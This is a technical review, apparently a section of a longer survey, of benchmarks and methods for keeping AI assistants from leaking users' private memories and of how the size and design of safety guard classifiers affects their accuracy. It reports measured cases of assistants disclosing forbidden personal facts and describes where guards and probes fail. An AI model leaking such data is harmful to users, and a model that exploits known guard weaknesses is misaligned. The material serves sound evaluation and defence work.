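A chatbot with a long memory may have stored details of its user's divorce, debts and blood pressure, and it has to decide which of these are appropriate to mention in a letter to a landlord. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar et al., 2025) tests this with ten invented users, who have on average 147 recorded attributes and 46 tasks each. The assistant receives all the memories and a task, such as applying for a bank loan, and writes the message. The prompt does not include the norms, so the assistant itself must decide what to withhold.

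GPT-5 labeled pairs of an attribute and a task by playing three kinds of people, ranging from one who guards their privacy closely to one who hardly worries about it. A pair received a label only if all the answers agreed. On average, a task has about 7 attributes that the message needs and 84 that it should leave out, and the rest have no label.

The leak score is the share of attributes that a model revealed at least once in any task where it should have withheld them, across five attempts at each task. Completeness is the average share of the needed attributes that a message contains.

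| Model | Attributes leaked | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) | 44.4% | 54.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 56.9% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3 (32 billion) | 69.1% | 57.6% |

GPT-4o leaked the least but also supplied the fewest of the needed facts. Qwen3 supplied many more of them but eventually leaked more than two thirds of the attributes.

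The leak score is a worst-case measure, so it rises with the number of messages. If a model reveals an attribute with probability p in each message, the chance that it does so at least once in n messages is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The average attribute is forbidden in about 26 of a user's 46 tasks, and five attempts at each make 130 messages. Over 130 messages, a p of only 0.22% is enough to produce GPT-5's score of 25%. But about 84 attributes are forbidden in each message, so even this rate means roughly one leak in every five or six messages. The true rate must be higher if GPT-5 tends to leak the same attributes repeatedly.

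Models often chose the right topic but shared the wrong details. GPT-5 gave a university's financial aid office 82% of the financial facts the office needed, but also revealed 14% of the financial facts that GPT-5 should have withheld. Stricter privacy instructions made GPT-5 leak less but also omit more of the needed facts. By contrast, reasoning before writing reduced leaks from a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters and barely affected how much of the needed information it shared.

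These results depend on GPT-5's judgments of what is proper. Leaving out the disputed pairs reduces that problem, but people might still judge some cases differently. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) adds that the released dataset lacks many of its labels and that some memories make sense only alongside others, which makes the results hard to reproduce.

### Training in both directions

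*It Takes Two* (KAIST, May 2026) reports that training made a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model leak less on CIMemories. After 48 tasks, the original model had leaked about 26% of the attributes, and the trained model had leaked less than 5%.

The training examples state which facts each task allows and which it forbids. The model first explains why each allowed fact belongs in the message and why each forbidden fact does not. It then serves as its own teacher in two versions. One has read the reasons for sharing and the other the reasons for withholding. The student, which sees neither, learns to reduce

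loss = λ KL(π ‖ π_share) + (1 − λ) KL(π ‖ π_withhold),

where π is the student's set of probabilities for the next token, π_share and π_withhold are those of the two teachers, and λ is 0.5. KL again measures how badly one set of probabilities predicts another. For fixed teachers, the loss is lowest when the student's probability for each token is proportional to

π_share^λ × π_withhold^(1 − λ).

A token therefore needs a reasonable probability from both teachers. Suppose the sharing teacher gives a 50% chance to naming an illness and 50% to using a neutral phrase, while the withholding teacher gives them 2% and 98%. The geometric means are √(0.5 × 0.02) = 0.1 and √(0.5 × 0.98) = 0.7, so the student names the illness with probability 0.1/(0.1 + 0.7), or 12.5%.

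Reinforcement learning on the same examples used a single reward, the share of allowed facts in the message minus the share of forbidden ones. It lowered the leak score on CIMemories only to about 21%.

The CIMemories result does not measure completeness, so a model that simply shared less would score just as well. Another test set measures both leaks and completeness. The share of messages free of forbidden facts rose from 58% to 85%, while the share with the needed facts slipped from 66% to 64%. Messages that met both conditions rose from 36% to 55%. The model had therefore learned to select which facts to share, although it still failed in nearly half the cases. When the researchers used a fixed teacher with 32 billion parameters instead of the model itself, 51% of messages met both conditions, so a larger teacher did not help. The gains were also smaller in less familiar settings. On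 PrivacyLens, which tests assistants that use tools such as email, the leak rate fell only from 57% to 47%.

Training can also damage this ability. Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Collapse*, wrote 3,000 office tasks with two equally useful answers to each. In one set, the assistant used the user's emails and files on its own initiative, and in the other it asked first. Neither set contained an improper disclosure. Across six models, training on the first set cut PrivacyLens accuracy by an average of 70% relative to its starting level, and CIMemories accuracy by 15%. Training on the second set changed accuracy by less than 1.5%.

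Ordinary tests may not reveal the damage. The same team trained two models on conversations about emotional situations, and both lost between a fifth and a quarter of their accuracy on PrivacyLens. Their scores on a test of harmful requests changed by no more than 2%, and their general knowledge did not decline. A developer who fine-tunes an assistant for a friendlier tone therefore has to test its handling of private information separately.

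### Several people sharing one system

When a team shares an assistant, a fact can also reach the wrong colleague through shared memory or messages between agents. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand et al., 2026) measures this with 265 workplace scenarios. Each fact has one label for whether the task needs it and another for which users may see it. For example, someone scheduling a meeting needs to know that a colleague is busy from 10 to 11, but not that she has a medical appointment. The agents don't see the labels, so they have to decide for themselves what to share and with whom.

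Gupta and colleagues compared a single agent that holds everyone's information with a group of agents, one per user, that each hold only their own user's information. They instructed all agents to put privacy first. They ran each scenario three times and counted a leak if it happened in any run.

| Model and arrangement | Improper facts used | Facts exposed to the wrong user | Needed facts gathered | Correct decisions |
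|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, one shared agent | 40.3% | all | 98.7% | 83.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, one agent per user | 11.4% | 10.2% | 67.5% | 71.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, one shared agent | 24.8% | all | 97.0% | 73.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, one agent per user | 9.2% | 13.4% | 53.9% | 59.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, one shared agent | 19.3% | all | 90.6% | 76.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, one agent per user | 11.9% | 13.1% | 69.4% | 41.9% |

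The shared agent exposes every fact by definition, because it knows everything and all users talk to it. Splitting the information among several agents reduced improper use, largely because the agents passed on less of everything, including what the task required. Every scenario can be solved while respecting all the labels, so the conflict between privacy and usefulness comes from the systems, not the tasks. Yet 80% to 100% of runs leaked something or missed a needed fact, depending on the model and arrangement.

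The models rarely used facts that were obviously irrelevant. As a shared agent, GPT-5.6 Sol used only 0.2% of the personal facts unrelated to the task, but it used 36% of the private details attached to a needed fact, such as the reason for an absence, and 43% of the facts that looked relevant but should not have affected the decision. A guard with a fixed taxonomy would do little to prevent these errors.

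Gupta and colleagues also tested two guards that filter what the shared GPT-5.6 Sol agent gathers. Both cut the share of improper facts from 25% to about 6%, but the share of needed facts fell from 97% to 78% and 75%. When a model with 4 billion parameters, specially trained in contextual integrity, served as the agent itself, it used 76% of the improper facts and gathered only 75% of the needed ones. Gupta and colleagues think its small size is probably the cause. However, comparing it with much larger general models does not separate the effect of size from that of training, and the KAIST model, which has the same number of parameters, improved greatly on other tests.

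### A guard between the memory and the assistant

A guard can also act earlier, by deciding which memories the assistant can read. *HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 729 messages that an assistant had to write for a given recipient and purpose. The assistant, GPT-5.6 Luna, worked with several memory systems and was not told in the prompt which facts were appropriate to share. The guard, a language model with a written policy, read each retrieved memory together with the request and passed on sensitive information only when the task clearly needed it.

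| Memory system | Forbidden facts shared | Allowed facts shared | Messages both helpful and free of leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2% | 26.5% | 33.2% |
| Recent history in the prompt | 50.8% | 96.5% | 29.1% |
| Mem0 | 50.2% | 84.6% | 22.8% |
| Letta | 45.5% | 78.3% | 23.2% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 53.3% | 96.1% | 26.8% |
| MilaMem | 35.3% | 63.1% | 30.9% |
| MilaMem with the guard | 16.7% | 57.5% | 46.0% |

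Without the guard, an assistant with no memory produced more messages that were both helpful and free of leaks than an assistant with any of the memory systems. MilaMem, the team's own prototype, leaked less than the other memory systems, but mainly because it supplied less information. It shared 30% fewer forbidden facts than keeping the recent history in the prompt did, but also 35% fewer allowed ones. The guard was far more selective, removing 53% of MilaMem's remaining leaks and only 9% of the allowed facts.

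This guard accepts or rejects each memory as a whole. If a memory contains both a fact the recipient needs and one they should not see, either decision is partly wrong, and a larger guard would have the same problem. The designers suggest letting the guard remove the forbidden part instead.

The same team tested a guard on what a user allows the system to store. They combined 96 facts with 12 policies, such as a request not to keep health information. Each policy forbids one category, so every fact is forbidden under one policy and permitted under the other eleven. The guard had the policy in its prompt. Without the guard, MilaMem kept everything. With it, 84.5% of the permitted facts and at most 15.6% of the forbidden ones remained retrievable. Plain accuracy would still rank the system without a guard first, because only 96 of the 1,152 combinations are forbidden. Keeping everything is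 right in 92% of combinations, while the guarded system is right in about 85%.

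## Do larger guard models do better?

Within a family of guard models, the larger model usually scores higher. The gap ranges from almost nothing to 25 points, and in a few tests the smaller model scored higher. Differences in training explain much of this variation. Most of the tests use fixed categories of harm, so they offer little evidence about rules that depend on context.

### One training recipe at several sizes

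Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *GuardReasoner*, trained one guard design at three sizes on the same data, for ordinary harm categories. GPT-4o wrote out the reasoning behind the labels of about 127,000 examples from four safety datasets. Models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters learned to write similar reasoning before each verdict, then trained further on examples that they sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. The table gives F1 scores across 13 benchmarks:

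| Task | 1 billion | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting harmful prompts | 77.7 | 80.8 | 81.1 |
| Spotting harmful responses | 79.1 | 80.8 | 81.2 |
| Spotting refusals | 88.5 | 86.0 | 90.0 |
| Average | 81.8 | 82.5 | 84.1 |

Using eight times as many parameters added 2.3 points, and using more training data added about as much. In the first stage of training, going from about 100,000 to 127,500 examples raised the smallest model's score on harmful prompts from 76.1 to 78.6. The largest model trained on the smaller set scored 77.8.

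The ranking reversed when the models trained on the labels of all four datasets without the written reasoning. The smallest model then averaged 74.7, the middle one 72.7 and the largest 67.5. With the labels of only one dataset, the largest model led the smallest by 4.6 points. A developer who ran only the four-dataset version would have concluded that larger guards are worse.

Wrong benchmark labels can hide a better model's advantage, because it loses points for correct answers. Three people reviewed a sample of apparent errors and corrected the labels they judged wrong. With the corrected labels, the largest model's lead on harmful prompts grew from 3.4 to 6.1 points. But the reviewers seem to have started from the largest model's errors and seen its explanations, so the corrections probably favoured it.

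In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison that included runtime policies. They rewrote 1,000 safety cases in several forms, including a prompt, a conversation and a log of an AI agent's actions. Part of the training loss pulls together the network's vectors for different forms of the same case. They started from Qwen3Guard models of three sizes and tested the results on DynaBench, PolicyGuardBench (whether an agent's behaviour breaks a supplied policy) and ATBench (whether an agent's behaviour is unsafe in general).

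| F1 score | DynaBench | PolicyGuardBench | ATBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion | 56.7 | 4.3 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3Guard, 4 billion | 70.4 | 8.0 | 8.3 |
| UniGuard, 0.6 billion | 74.9 | 64.8 | 66.4 |
| UniGuard, 4 billion | 74.7 | 65.8 | 67.1 |
| UniGuard, 8 billion | 75.0 | 65.8 | 66.8 |

Before this training, the 4-billion-parameter model led the small one by 14 points on DynaBench, but afterwards it had no lead. Adding policies from PolicyGuardBench's own training set raised the small model's score on that benchmark by 5.5 points, while a model 13 times as large gained only 1 point.

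DynaBench may be a poor test of whether larger guard models do better. In tests by Pham and colleagues, a 4-billion-parameter DynaGuard scored 75.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 75.3 and GPT-5.2 scored 76.9, all within two points of the smallest UniGuard. UniGuard's main training data contained no operator policies. If guards can score well on DynaBench by using hints in the conversations, as DynaGuard may have done, the benchmark barely tests whether they can apply a policy and is unlikely to show whether larger models do this better.

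### Comparing released guards

Other studies compare guards as their developers released them. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guards, most of which have fixed taxonomies. The benchmark, also known as GuardSet-X, draws on more than 150 real policies in eight domains, such as finance, law and human resources. For each rule, a language model wrote texts that break it, then reworded them into safe texts on the same subject, so about half the examples are unsafe.

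Kang and colleagues compared two pairs of guard models for size, and the smaller model had the higher average score in both. Llama Guard 3 averaged 48.5 with 1 billion parameters and 42.3 with 8 billion, and IBM's Granite Guardian averaged 77.4 with 3 billion and 74.9 with 5 billion. The researchers conclude that scale alone does not guarantee better moderation.

That conclusion may be right, but the Llama Guard result doesn't support it. The F1 score combines recall, the share of unsafe texts that a guard flags, with precision, the share of flagged texts that really are unsafe. Anyone who knows the F1 score and the recall can work out the precision:

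precision = F1 × recall / (2 × recall − F1).

For the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard, this gives about 48% to 50% in every domain. Since half of the texts are unsafe, the guard did no better than flagging texts at random. The larger guard flagged far fewer texts but was right more often, with a precision of about 80% on social-media messages and 98% on cybersecurity. The smaller guard still had the higher F1 score, because F1 drops when a guard misses many unsafe texts.

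The two Granite guards also differ in how readily they flag text. On legal texts, the smaller guard caught 74% of violations with about 87% precision, and the larger caught 51% with about 98% precision. A lower threshold might have let the larger guard match or beat the smaller one. Kang's group left out a third pair, Google's ShieldGemma, because both versions scored poorly, though the 9-billion-parameter version beat the 2-billion-parameter one in every domain.

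Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, found the opposite for the same two Llama Guards. Their benchmark has 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese, along with the reasoning and final responses that four language models produced. Three other models voted on whether each text was safe. The table gives F1 scores for the smallest and largest guard in each family. (PolyGuard is a family of guards and has nothing to do with the Poly-Guard benchmark.)

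| Family | Parameters | Prompts | Reasoning | Final responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 1 → 8 billion | 48.4 → 73.1 | 52.9 → 63.1 | 51.0 → 66.0 |
| ShieldGemma | 2 → 9 billion | 49.4 → 60.5 | 53.9 → 59.0 | 50.4 → 57.9 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6 → 8 billion | 85.5 → 88.4 | 71.8 → 75.7 | 81.5 → 83.6 |
| PolyGuard | 0.5 → 8 billion | 83.5 → 91.2 | 65.9 → 82.6 | 68.7 → 84.2 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 0.6 → 8 billion | 88.2 → 88.3 | 76.6 → 84.3 | 81.7 → 86.1 |

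The larger guard scored higher in all fifteen comparisons, though one was nearly a tie. The small Llama Guard scored about 48 on both benchmarks, while a coin toss would score about 53 on TRACE's prompts. The large one scored 73 on TRACE's prompts but 42 on Poly-Guard, probably because Poly-Guard covers conduct outside the usual harm categories. The 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard caught 70% of Poly-Guard's cybersecurity violations but only 7.5% of its code-generation violations, which include insecure programming and biased code.

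Guard size sometimes mattered more for classifying reasoning than for classifying prompts. The two YuFeng guards tied on prompts but scored 8 points apart on reasoning. A model's reasoning can contain harmful detail even when its final response is a refusal, and developers mostly train guards on prompts and responses. Larger guards may do better on reasoning because it is unfamiliar, as the larger Qwen3Guard did on DynaBench before any extra training.

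Between families, training easily outweighed size. On reasoning, the smallest YuFeng guard scored 76.6, while Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion parameters, scored 50.7.

### An encoder that matches a reasoning guard

Na trained LeanGuard, an encoder with 395 million parameters, on the GuardReasoner examples without their written reasoning. It averaged 82.9 on the same 13 benchmarks. The smallest GuardReasoner, with 1.24 billion parameters, scored 82.1 when Na ran it. LeanGuard's pretraining is newer than GuardReasoner's, so Na claims only that a small single-pass guard is good enough for these benchmarks.

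Na also examined whether GuardReasoner's written reasoning affects its verdicts. Sampling the reasoning several times and taking a majority vote changed the verdict on only 5.08% of inputs. This does not prove that the reasoning has no effect, because sound reasoning should also reach the same answer each time. Na then used a simple classifier, trained to predict the verdict from the network's internal vectors at the end of the reasoning. Its confidence was about 0.67 both near the start of the reasoning and at the end, which more directly suggests that most verdicts were fixed before the guard wrote out its reasons.

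None of this shows that such a small guard can handle context-dependent rules. Of the 13 test sets, six ask whether a prompt is harmful, five whether a response is harmful and two whether a response is a refusal. None includes an operator's policy, a list of permissions or information about who may see what. The task is also simple for the encoder, since a single number computed from its internal vector ranks a random harmful text above a random harmless one about 93% of the time. Na expects written reasoning to help with multi-step policies and compositional rules, where one rule affects another. Length is another obstacle, because Na's main comparison gives the encoder at most 512 tokens, and a policy with thirty rules could easily use all of them.

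### Does the type of rule explain the conflict?

If context-dependent rules needed more capacity, size should matter more under runtime policies than under fixed taxonomies. The results don't follow that pattern:

| Comparison | Type of rule | Parameters | Change in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner, average | fixed taxonomy | 1 → 8 billion | +2.3 |
| TRACE prompts, five families | fixed taxonomy | 0.5–2 → 8–9 billion | +0.03 to +24.8 |
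| Poly-Guard, Llama Guard 3 | fixed taxonomy | 1 → 8 billion | −6.2 |
| Poly-Guard, Granite Guardian | fixed taxonomy | 3 → 5 billion | −2.5 |
| UniGuard on DynaBench | runtime policy | 0.6 → 8 billion | +0.1 |
| UniGuard on PolicyGuardBench | runtime policy | 0.6 → 8 billion | +1.0 |

The largest gain and the largest loss from increasing model size both occurred with fixed taxonomies. Results with runtime policies are no more consistent. UniGuard gained almost nothing from size, while the 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard beat the 20-billion-parameter one by 11 points on single SafePyramid rules with exceptions and conditions. The difficulty of the rules may matter more than whether the guard reads them at runtime, but two large models are weak evidence for this.

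Differences in how the researchers trained and tested the guards explain more of the conflict. GuardReasoner's reversal shows that changing the training data and the form of the answers can make larger guards do worse instead of better. GuardReasoner's two smaller versions also start from a different model (Llama 3.2) than the largest (Llama 3.1), so even this fairly clean comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

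Two guards with similar F1 scores can also differ greatly in how much harmful text they catch at a low false-alarm rate. LeanGuard and the small GuardReasoner had F1 scores less than a point apart. But when Na set the thresholds so that only 1% of harmless texts triggered a false alarm, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of the harmful texts and GuardReasoner caught 10.1%. Na attributes the gap to the reasoning guard's confidence scores, which sit close to 0 or 1 and so rank doubtful cases poorly.

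Errors in the training labels affect scores about as much as adding parameters does. Flipping 10% of LeanGuard's training labels lowered its score by 0.9 points. Going from 1 to 3 billion parameters raised GuardReasoner's average by 0.75.

### Small classifiers on a large model's hidden states

Some classifiers are small only because they reuse what a larger main model has computed. As the main model reads a conversation, each of its layers computes a vector, called a hidden state, for every token. A probe is a small classifier that takes one of these vectors as input. It adds little computation because the main model produces the vectors anyway. But most of the capacity is in the main model, so a successful probe doesn't show that an equally small standalone guard could apply the same rule.

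The safety polytope of Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, is a probe with a geometric form. A learned layer turns the hidden state into a vector f of 16,384 features, replacing negative values with zero. The classifier then checks K linear constraints:

φ_k · f ≤ ξ_k for k = 1, 2, …, K,

where each φ_k is a learned vector and each ξ_k a learned threshold. A text counts as safe only if it meets all K constraints. Each constraint keeps one side of a flat boundary, and the region that satisfies them all is called a polytope. Training adjusts the constraints and the added layer but leaves the main model alone. Even this "small" classifier has about 67 million weights in the added layer when the hidden state has 4,096 entries, as in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

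An exception rule can need very few constraints if its facts are already features. In the hospital policy with three rules, let c, e, r, p and s equal 1 when the patient is in the nurse's care, there is an emergency, she has entered a reason, the record has psychiatric notes, and the patient has consented. Each equals 0 otherwise. Two constraints then give the right verdict in every case:

2c + e + r ≥ 2 and s ≥ p.

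The first holds if the patient is in her care, or if there is both an emergency and a reason. The second fails only when the record has psychiatric notes and there is no consent.

Other rules are impossible for any polytope to represent in a given feature space. If two points satisfy a linear constraint, so does every point between them, so a polytope's safe region is always convex. Suppose the only features are the requester's number i and the record's number j. The own-record rule needs just two constraints, i − j ≤ 1/2 and j − i ≤ 1/2, for any number of people. The opposite rule lets staff open any record except their own. Person 1 may open record 3, and person 3 may open record 1. The point halfway between these two is person 2 opening record 2, which the rule forbids. The classifier therefore gets at least one of these three cases wrong, however many constraints it has.

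This limit holds only while the features stay fixed. The opposite rule needs one constraint, |i − j| ≥ 1/2, if |i − j| is a feature. The learned layer in the safety polytope can compute that feature as max(i − j, 0) + max(j − i, 0) if the hidden state contains both numbers in a usable form. No added layer can recover the requester's identity if the hidden state lacks it.

### How many constraints the probes needed

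Chen and colleagues varied the number of constraints from 1 to 60 on BeaverTails, a dataset with 14 categories of harm. On hidden states from Ministral, a model with 8 billion parameters, average accuracy rose from 76.8% with one constraint to 82.5% with 40, then stopped improving. The effect of adding constraints varied widely by category. With Llama 2, accuracy on drug abuse was highest with one constraint, at 93.7%, while accuracy on animal abuse rose from 60% with one constraint to 92% with ten. Many of the constraints were rarely active during training, so the learned boundary was simpler than the number of constraints suggests.

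An ordinary neural network of about the same size classified better than the polytope. On another benchmark, it reached 97.3% with Llama 2, compared with 91.2% for the polytope, and it also led with the other two main models. But when Chen's group used the classifiers to adjust the main model's hidden states as it generated text, the polytope was usually better at preventing harmful responses.

In a July 2026 follow-up, *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, Uehara, Imai and colleagues trained a separate polytope for each category of harm. They replaced the learned layer with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each hidden state from a few active features. They also started each constraint from the centre of a cluster of unsafe examples instead of a random direction. On Qwen3.5-9B, two constraints then worked best for 12 of the 14 categories,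 with accuracies between about 95% and 99%.

With random starting directions, the best number of constraints on the smaller Qwen2-1.5B ranged from 5 to 25. This suggests that a polytope can need many constraints because of a poor starting point rather than a complicated boundary. But Uehara and colleagues did not search for the best number with random starts on the 9-billion-parameter model, and on the smaller model, using fewer constraints with the autoencoder sometimes came with lower accuracy. Accuracy on child abuse was 83.3% with two constraints and the autoencoder, compared with 93.1% with five constraints and random starts.

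The choice of main model made a difference of about 8 points, compared with about 3 for the choice of layer. For misinformation, the autoencoder version reached 69% on Qwen2-1.5B and 95% on Qwen3.5-9B. The larger model is also newer, so size may not fully explain the improvement. The extra accuracy clearly came from the hidden states, not from additional constraints.

Uehara's group also tried cones in place of the polytope's flat boundaries. A text is unsafe if it falls inside any cone, so the safe region no longer has to be convex. With one classifier for all 14 categories and 36 constraints, cones reached 95.6% accuracy and the polytope 94.0%. The group attributes the polytope's lower score to constraint vectors of unequal length, so the gap is weak evidence that requiring a convex safe region lowered accuracy. BeaverTails has fixed harm categories, and neither study tested a rule about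 who may see which information.

The polytope check took 0.18 milliseconds, not counting the main model's own run, while an 8-billion-parameter guard from NVIDIA took about 59. Uehara and colleagues compared the two on 482 prompts, with Qwen2-1.5B as the main model:

| Method | Harmful requests blocked | Helpful requests allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Main model alone | 82.4% | 96.5% |
| With the polytope | 84.1% | 89.3% |
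| With NVIDIA's guard on responses | 83.0% | 95.5% |
| With NVIDIA's guard on prompts | 82.4% | 89.4% |

The polytope stopped fewer than two additional harmful requests in every hundred, and it blocked about seven additional helpful ones. A developer would probably not accept that trade if the probe's output alone determined what was blocked, but might if a slower model reviewed everything the probe flagged.

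## How can one tell that a safety classifier is too small for its rule?

A developer can show that a classifier is too small only by ruling out the other causes of its errors, one at a time. Developers currently have to borrow most of their tests from other fields, and nobody seems to have validated a test of guard-model capacity. Validating one would require trying it on guards with known limits, such as networks that the counting bound proves too small for a given table, and checking that it identifies them as too small.

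| Test | What it checks | Origin of the method |
|---|---|---|
| Add context and compare human labellers | Whether the input settles the verdict | Data labelling |
| Swap both entities | Whether the classifier uses the combination | Research on pictures with text |
| Fit the training cases and a shuffled table | Whether the network can hold that many verdicts | Studies of memorisation |
| Vary data and size separately | Whether data or size limits accuracy | Studies of scaling |
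| Allow more reasoning or split the policy | Whether steps or storage run short | Guard benchmarks |

The order of the tests matters because an early fault can make the later tests misleading. For example, if the input leaves out the nurse's name, a larger network will do no better than a small one, however complicated the rule is.

### Does the input settle the verdict?

The developer first gives the classifier everything the rule depends on, such as the requester's identity, the care list and the policy. If the errors disappear, either the input lacked that context or the classifier failed to retain it from training. Errors that remain may mean the classifier is too small, but they may also come from wrong labels or from training that taught it to ignore the context. Deleting the decisive rule from the policy, as in the tests of DynaGuard, can show whether the classifier ignores that rule.

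A classifier can also miss context because its input limit cuts the text off, and a larger network with the same limit would not fix that. *Semalith v1.4* (Addagada, 2026) describes a guard with 184 million parameters that reads at most 256 tokens. On the safety benchmark HarmBench, it caught 87% of the harmful requests in the standard part but only 18% of the 94 requests in the contextual part, which come with background text. Addagada calls this an architectural gap, but cutting off long inputs could produce the same result.

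Next, at least two people label the same cases with the same context. Suppose each is right with probability a and their mistakes are independent. They then agree with probability

a² + (1 − a)².

If two people agree on 90% of cases, that implies each is right about 95% of the time, so even a perfect classifier would appear wrong on about 5% of cases when judged against one person's labels. But high agreement does not prove that the labels are good, because two people can misread a policy in the same way.

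### How much of the information can the classifier use?

Adding context may change a classifier's confidence without changing many verdicts. Usable information, which Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) defined in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, measures such changes. Their example is an encrypted message, which contains everything the original does but is useless to a reader who cannot decrypt it. For an input X, a verdict Y and a chosen kind of classifier, the definition is

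I(X → Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X).

Here H(Y | X) is the lowest average of −log₂ f(y | x) that any classifier f of that kind can reach, where f(y | x) is the probability it gives to the correct verdict. H(Y) is the same quantity when the input is empty. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, estimate both quantities by training the same model once on real inputs and once on empty ones, then testing each version on new cases.

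*Data Checklist* (2024) describes a conditional version, which can measure what context adds to content. In the hospital's nine-cell matrix, each record is open to two of the three nurses. A classifier that sees only the record can do no better than give "allowed" a probability of two thirds, for an average log loss of 0.92 bits per case. One that also uses the nurse's name and the care list can reduce the loss to zero, so the context adds 0.92 bits. If a large guard gains 0.9 bits from the context and a small one gains 0.1, the information is in the input but the small guard isn't using it. That points to a lack of capacity, although poor training of the small guard would give the same numbers.

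Ethayarajh and colleagues also define a value for each case,

PVI(x → y) = log₂ f(y | x) − log₂ f₀(y),

where f₀ is the model trained on empty inputs. If f₀ gives the correct verdict a probability of one third and f gives it 0.9, the value is 1.43 bits. A negative value means that the input made the prediction worse. Some of the lowest values in a dataset of grammatical judgements belonged to mislabelled sentences, so a developer can look for wrong labels among such cases first. *Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly* (2023) adapts the measure to models that learn from examples in the prompt.

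Low usable information can also come from training for too long. In one experiment, usable information was lowest after ten passes through the training data, though accuracy had fallen only slightly. This happened because the models lost confidence in correct answers before they began to give wrong ones. A shortcut can also make usable information high. In a popular hate-speech dataset, just 50 potentially offensive words contained most of the information that BERT, an older language model, could use.

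### Does the classifier use the combination?

For a pair rule, the developer should test groups of four cases that cross two requesters with two items, such as Nurses Baker and Cole with the records of Mr Dunn and Ms Evans. An additive score cannot fit all four verdicts in a group, so it can be right in 75% of single cases and still get no group entirely right. The share of groups with all four verdicts correct is therefore a more useful measure than the share of correct single cases.

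A classifier that fails on many groups may still make some use of the combination. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, show how to measure this by computing the additive score that comes closest to a trained classifier. They developed the method for pictures with text, but it works for any two inputs. The developer runs the classifier on every requester with every item, including pairs that never occur in the data, and then calculates

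additive score(i, j) = average for requester i + average for item j − overall average.

Hessel and Lee prove that no other additive score has a smaller total squared difference from the classifier's scores. Here is an example with a threshold of zero:

| Pair | Correct verdict | Classifier's score | Additive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker, Dunn | allowed | 3 | 1.25 |
| Baker, Evans | forbidden | −1 | 0.75 |
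| Cole, Dunn | forbidden | −2 | −0.25 |
| Cole, Evans | allowed | 1 | −0.75 |

The classifier gets all four right and its additive approximation gets two wrong, so the classifier's success depends on the combination.

Hessel and Lee first checked the method on tasks that need both inputs. On artificial data whose label depended on the sign of an inner product, a neural network's accuracy fell from 99.0% to 53.8%, close to chance. They also used VQA 2.0, a set of questions about pictures, which its designers had balanced to require both inputs. There, the accuracy of the transformer LXMERT fell from 70.3% to 40.5%.

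They then tried seven tasks without this balancing, and on six of them the approximation did essentially as well as the full model. On one set of tweets with pictures, an additive model classified sentiment with 76.1% accuracy, and a model that could combine the inputs reached 80.9%. The additive approximation of the better model scored 80.7%, so almost none of the better model's advantage came from combining picture and text. Comparing only the two models would have wrongly suggested that the advantage came from combining them.

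When the approximation does much worse than the classifier, the developer should look for another cause of the remaining errors. When the approximation does as well as the classifier on a rule that depends on the pair, the classifier hasn't learned the combination. If the classifier is designed so that it can only add two separate scores, this failure is a limit of the design. A joint network may instead have had too little data, since learning combinations can take many examples. Hessel and Lee also suggest that a model may need to understand each input better before it can learn how they interact.

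Hessel and Lee warn that the method describes one trained model and doesn't reveal anything fundamental about the task. An additive score can do well on the available data even if the real rule is not additive. With one yes-or-no fact about each of two inputs, additive scores can express 14 of the 16 possible rules. The exceptions are "allow if the facts match" and its opposite. With three facts about each input, Hessel and Lee sampled more than five million random rules and found none that an additive score fits perfectly.

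### Hateful Memes as a model for the test

Kiela, Firooz and colleagues (2020) built a safety dataset on a similar principle in *The Hateful Memes Challenge*. Their example, which is mean rather than hateful, is a picture of a skunk with the caption "love the way you smell today". Replacing the skunk with roses makes the meme harmless, and so does changing only the caption to a remark about how skunks smell. For each hateful meme among the 10,000 in the dataset, the researchers tried to find a replacement picture and a replacement caption that would each reverse the label.

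In a 2020 test on hateful memes, a classifier that saw only the picture was right about 53% of the time, and one that saw only the caption was right 63% of the time. Averaging their scores, an additive method, also gave 63%. The best joint model reached 69%, and people reached 84.7%. The people who labelled the memes had a kappa of 0.684, where kappa measures agreement beyond chance and 1 means complete agreement. Some of the remaining errors are therefore probably disputes about what counts as hateful.

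Models have since improved a great deal. *Yuvion VL* (2026), from Alibaba's security laboratory, reports scores of 82.3 for Claude Opus 4.6, 81.4 for Kimi K2.5 and 74.0 for GPT-5.4. *MemeTAG* (2026), a specialised classifier, reached 74.1% accuracy. The comparison with people is only rough because the human figure comes from the original test set, while Alibaba used a later one. According to *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes* (2020), the later set includes harmless memes chosen to fool an older model.

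A small model's low score may be due to its training rather than its size. In *Learn Before You Judge*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) started with a 3-billion-parameter model that judged memes correctly in 63.1% of cases. Ordinary training on the labels raised this to 72.2%. With a different method, they taught the model background knowledge about the memes, then the labels, and finally gave it extra practice on cases where it was unsure. This version reached 80.2% without any added parameters.

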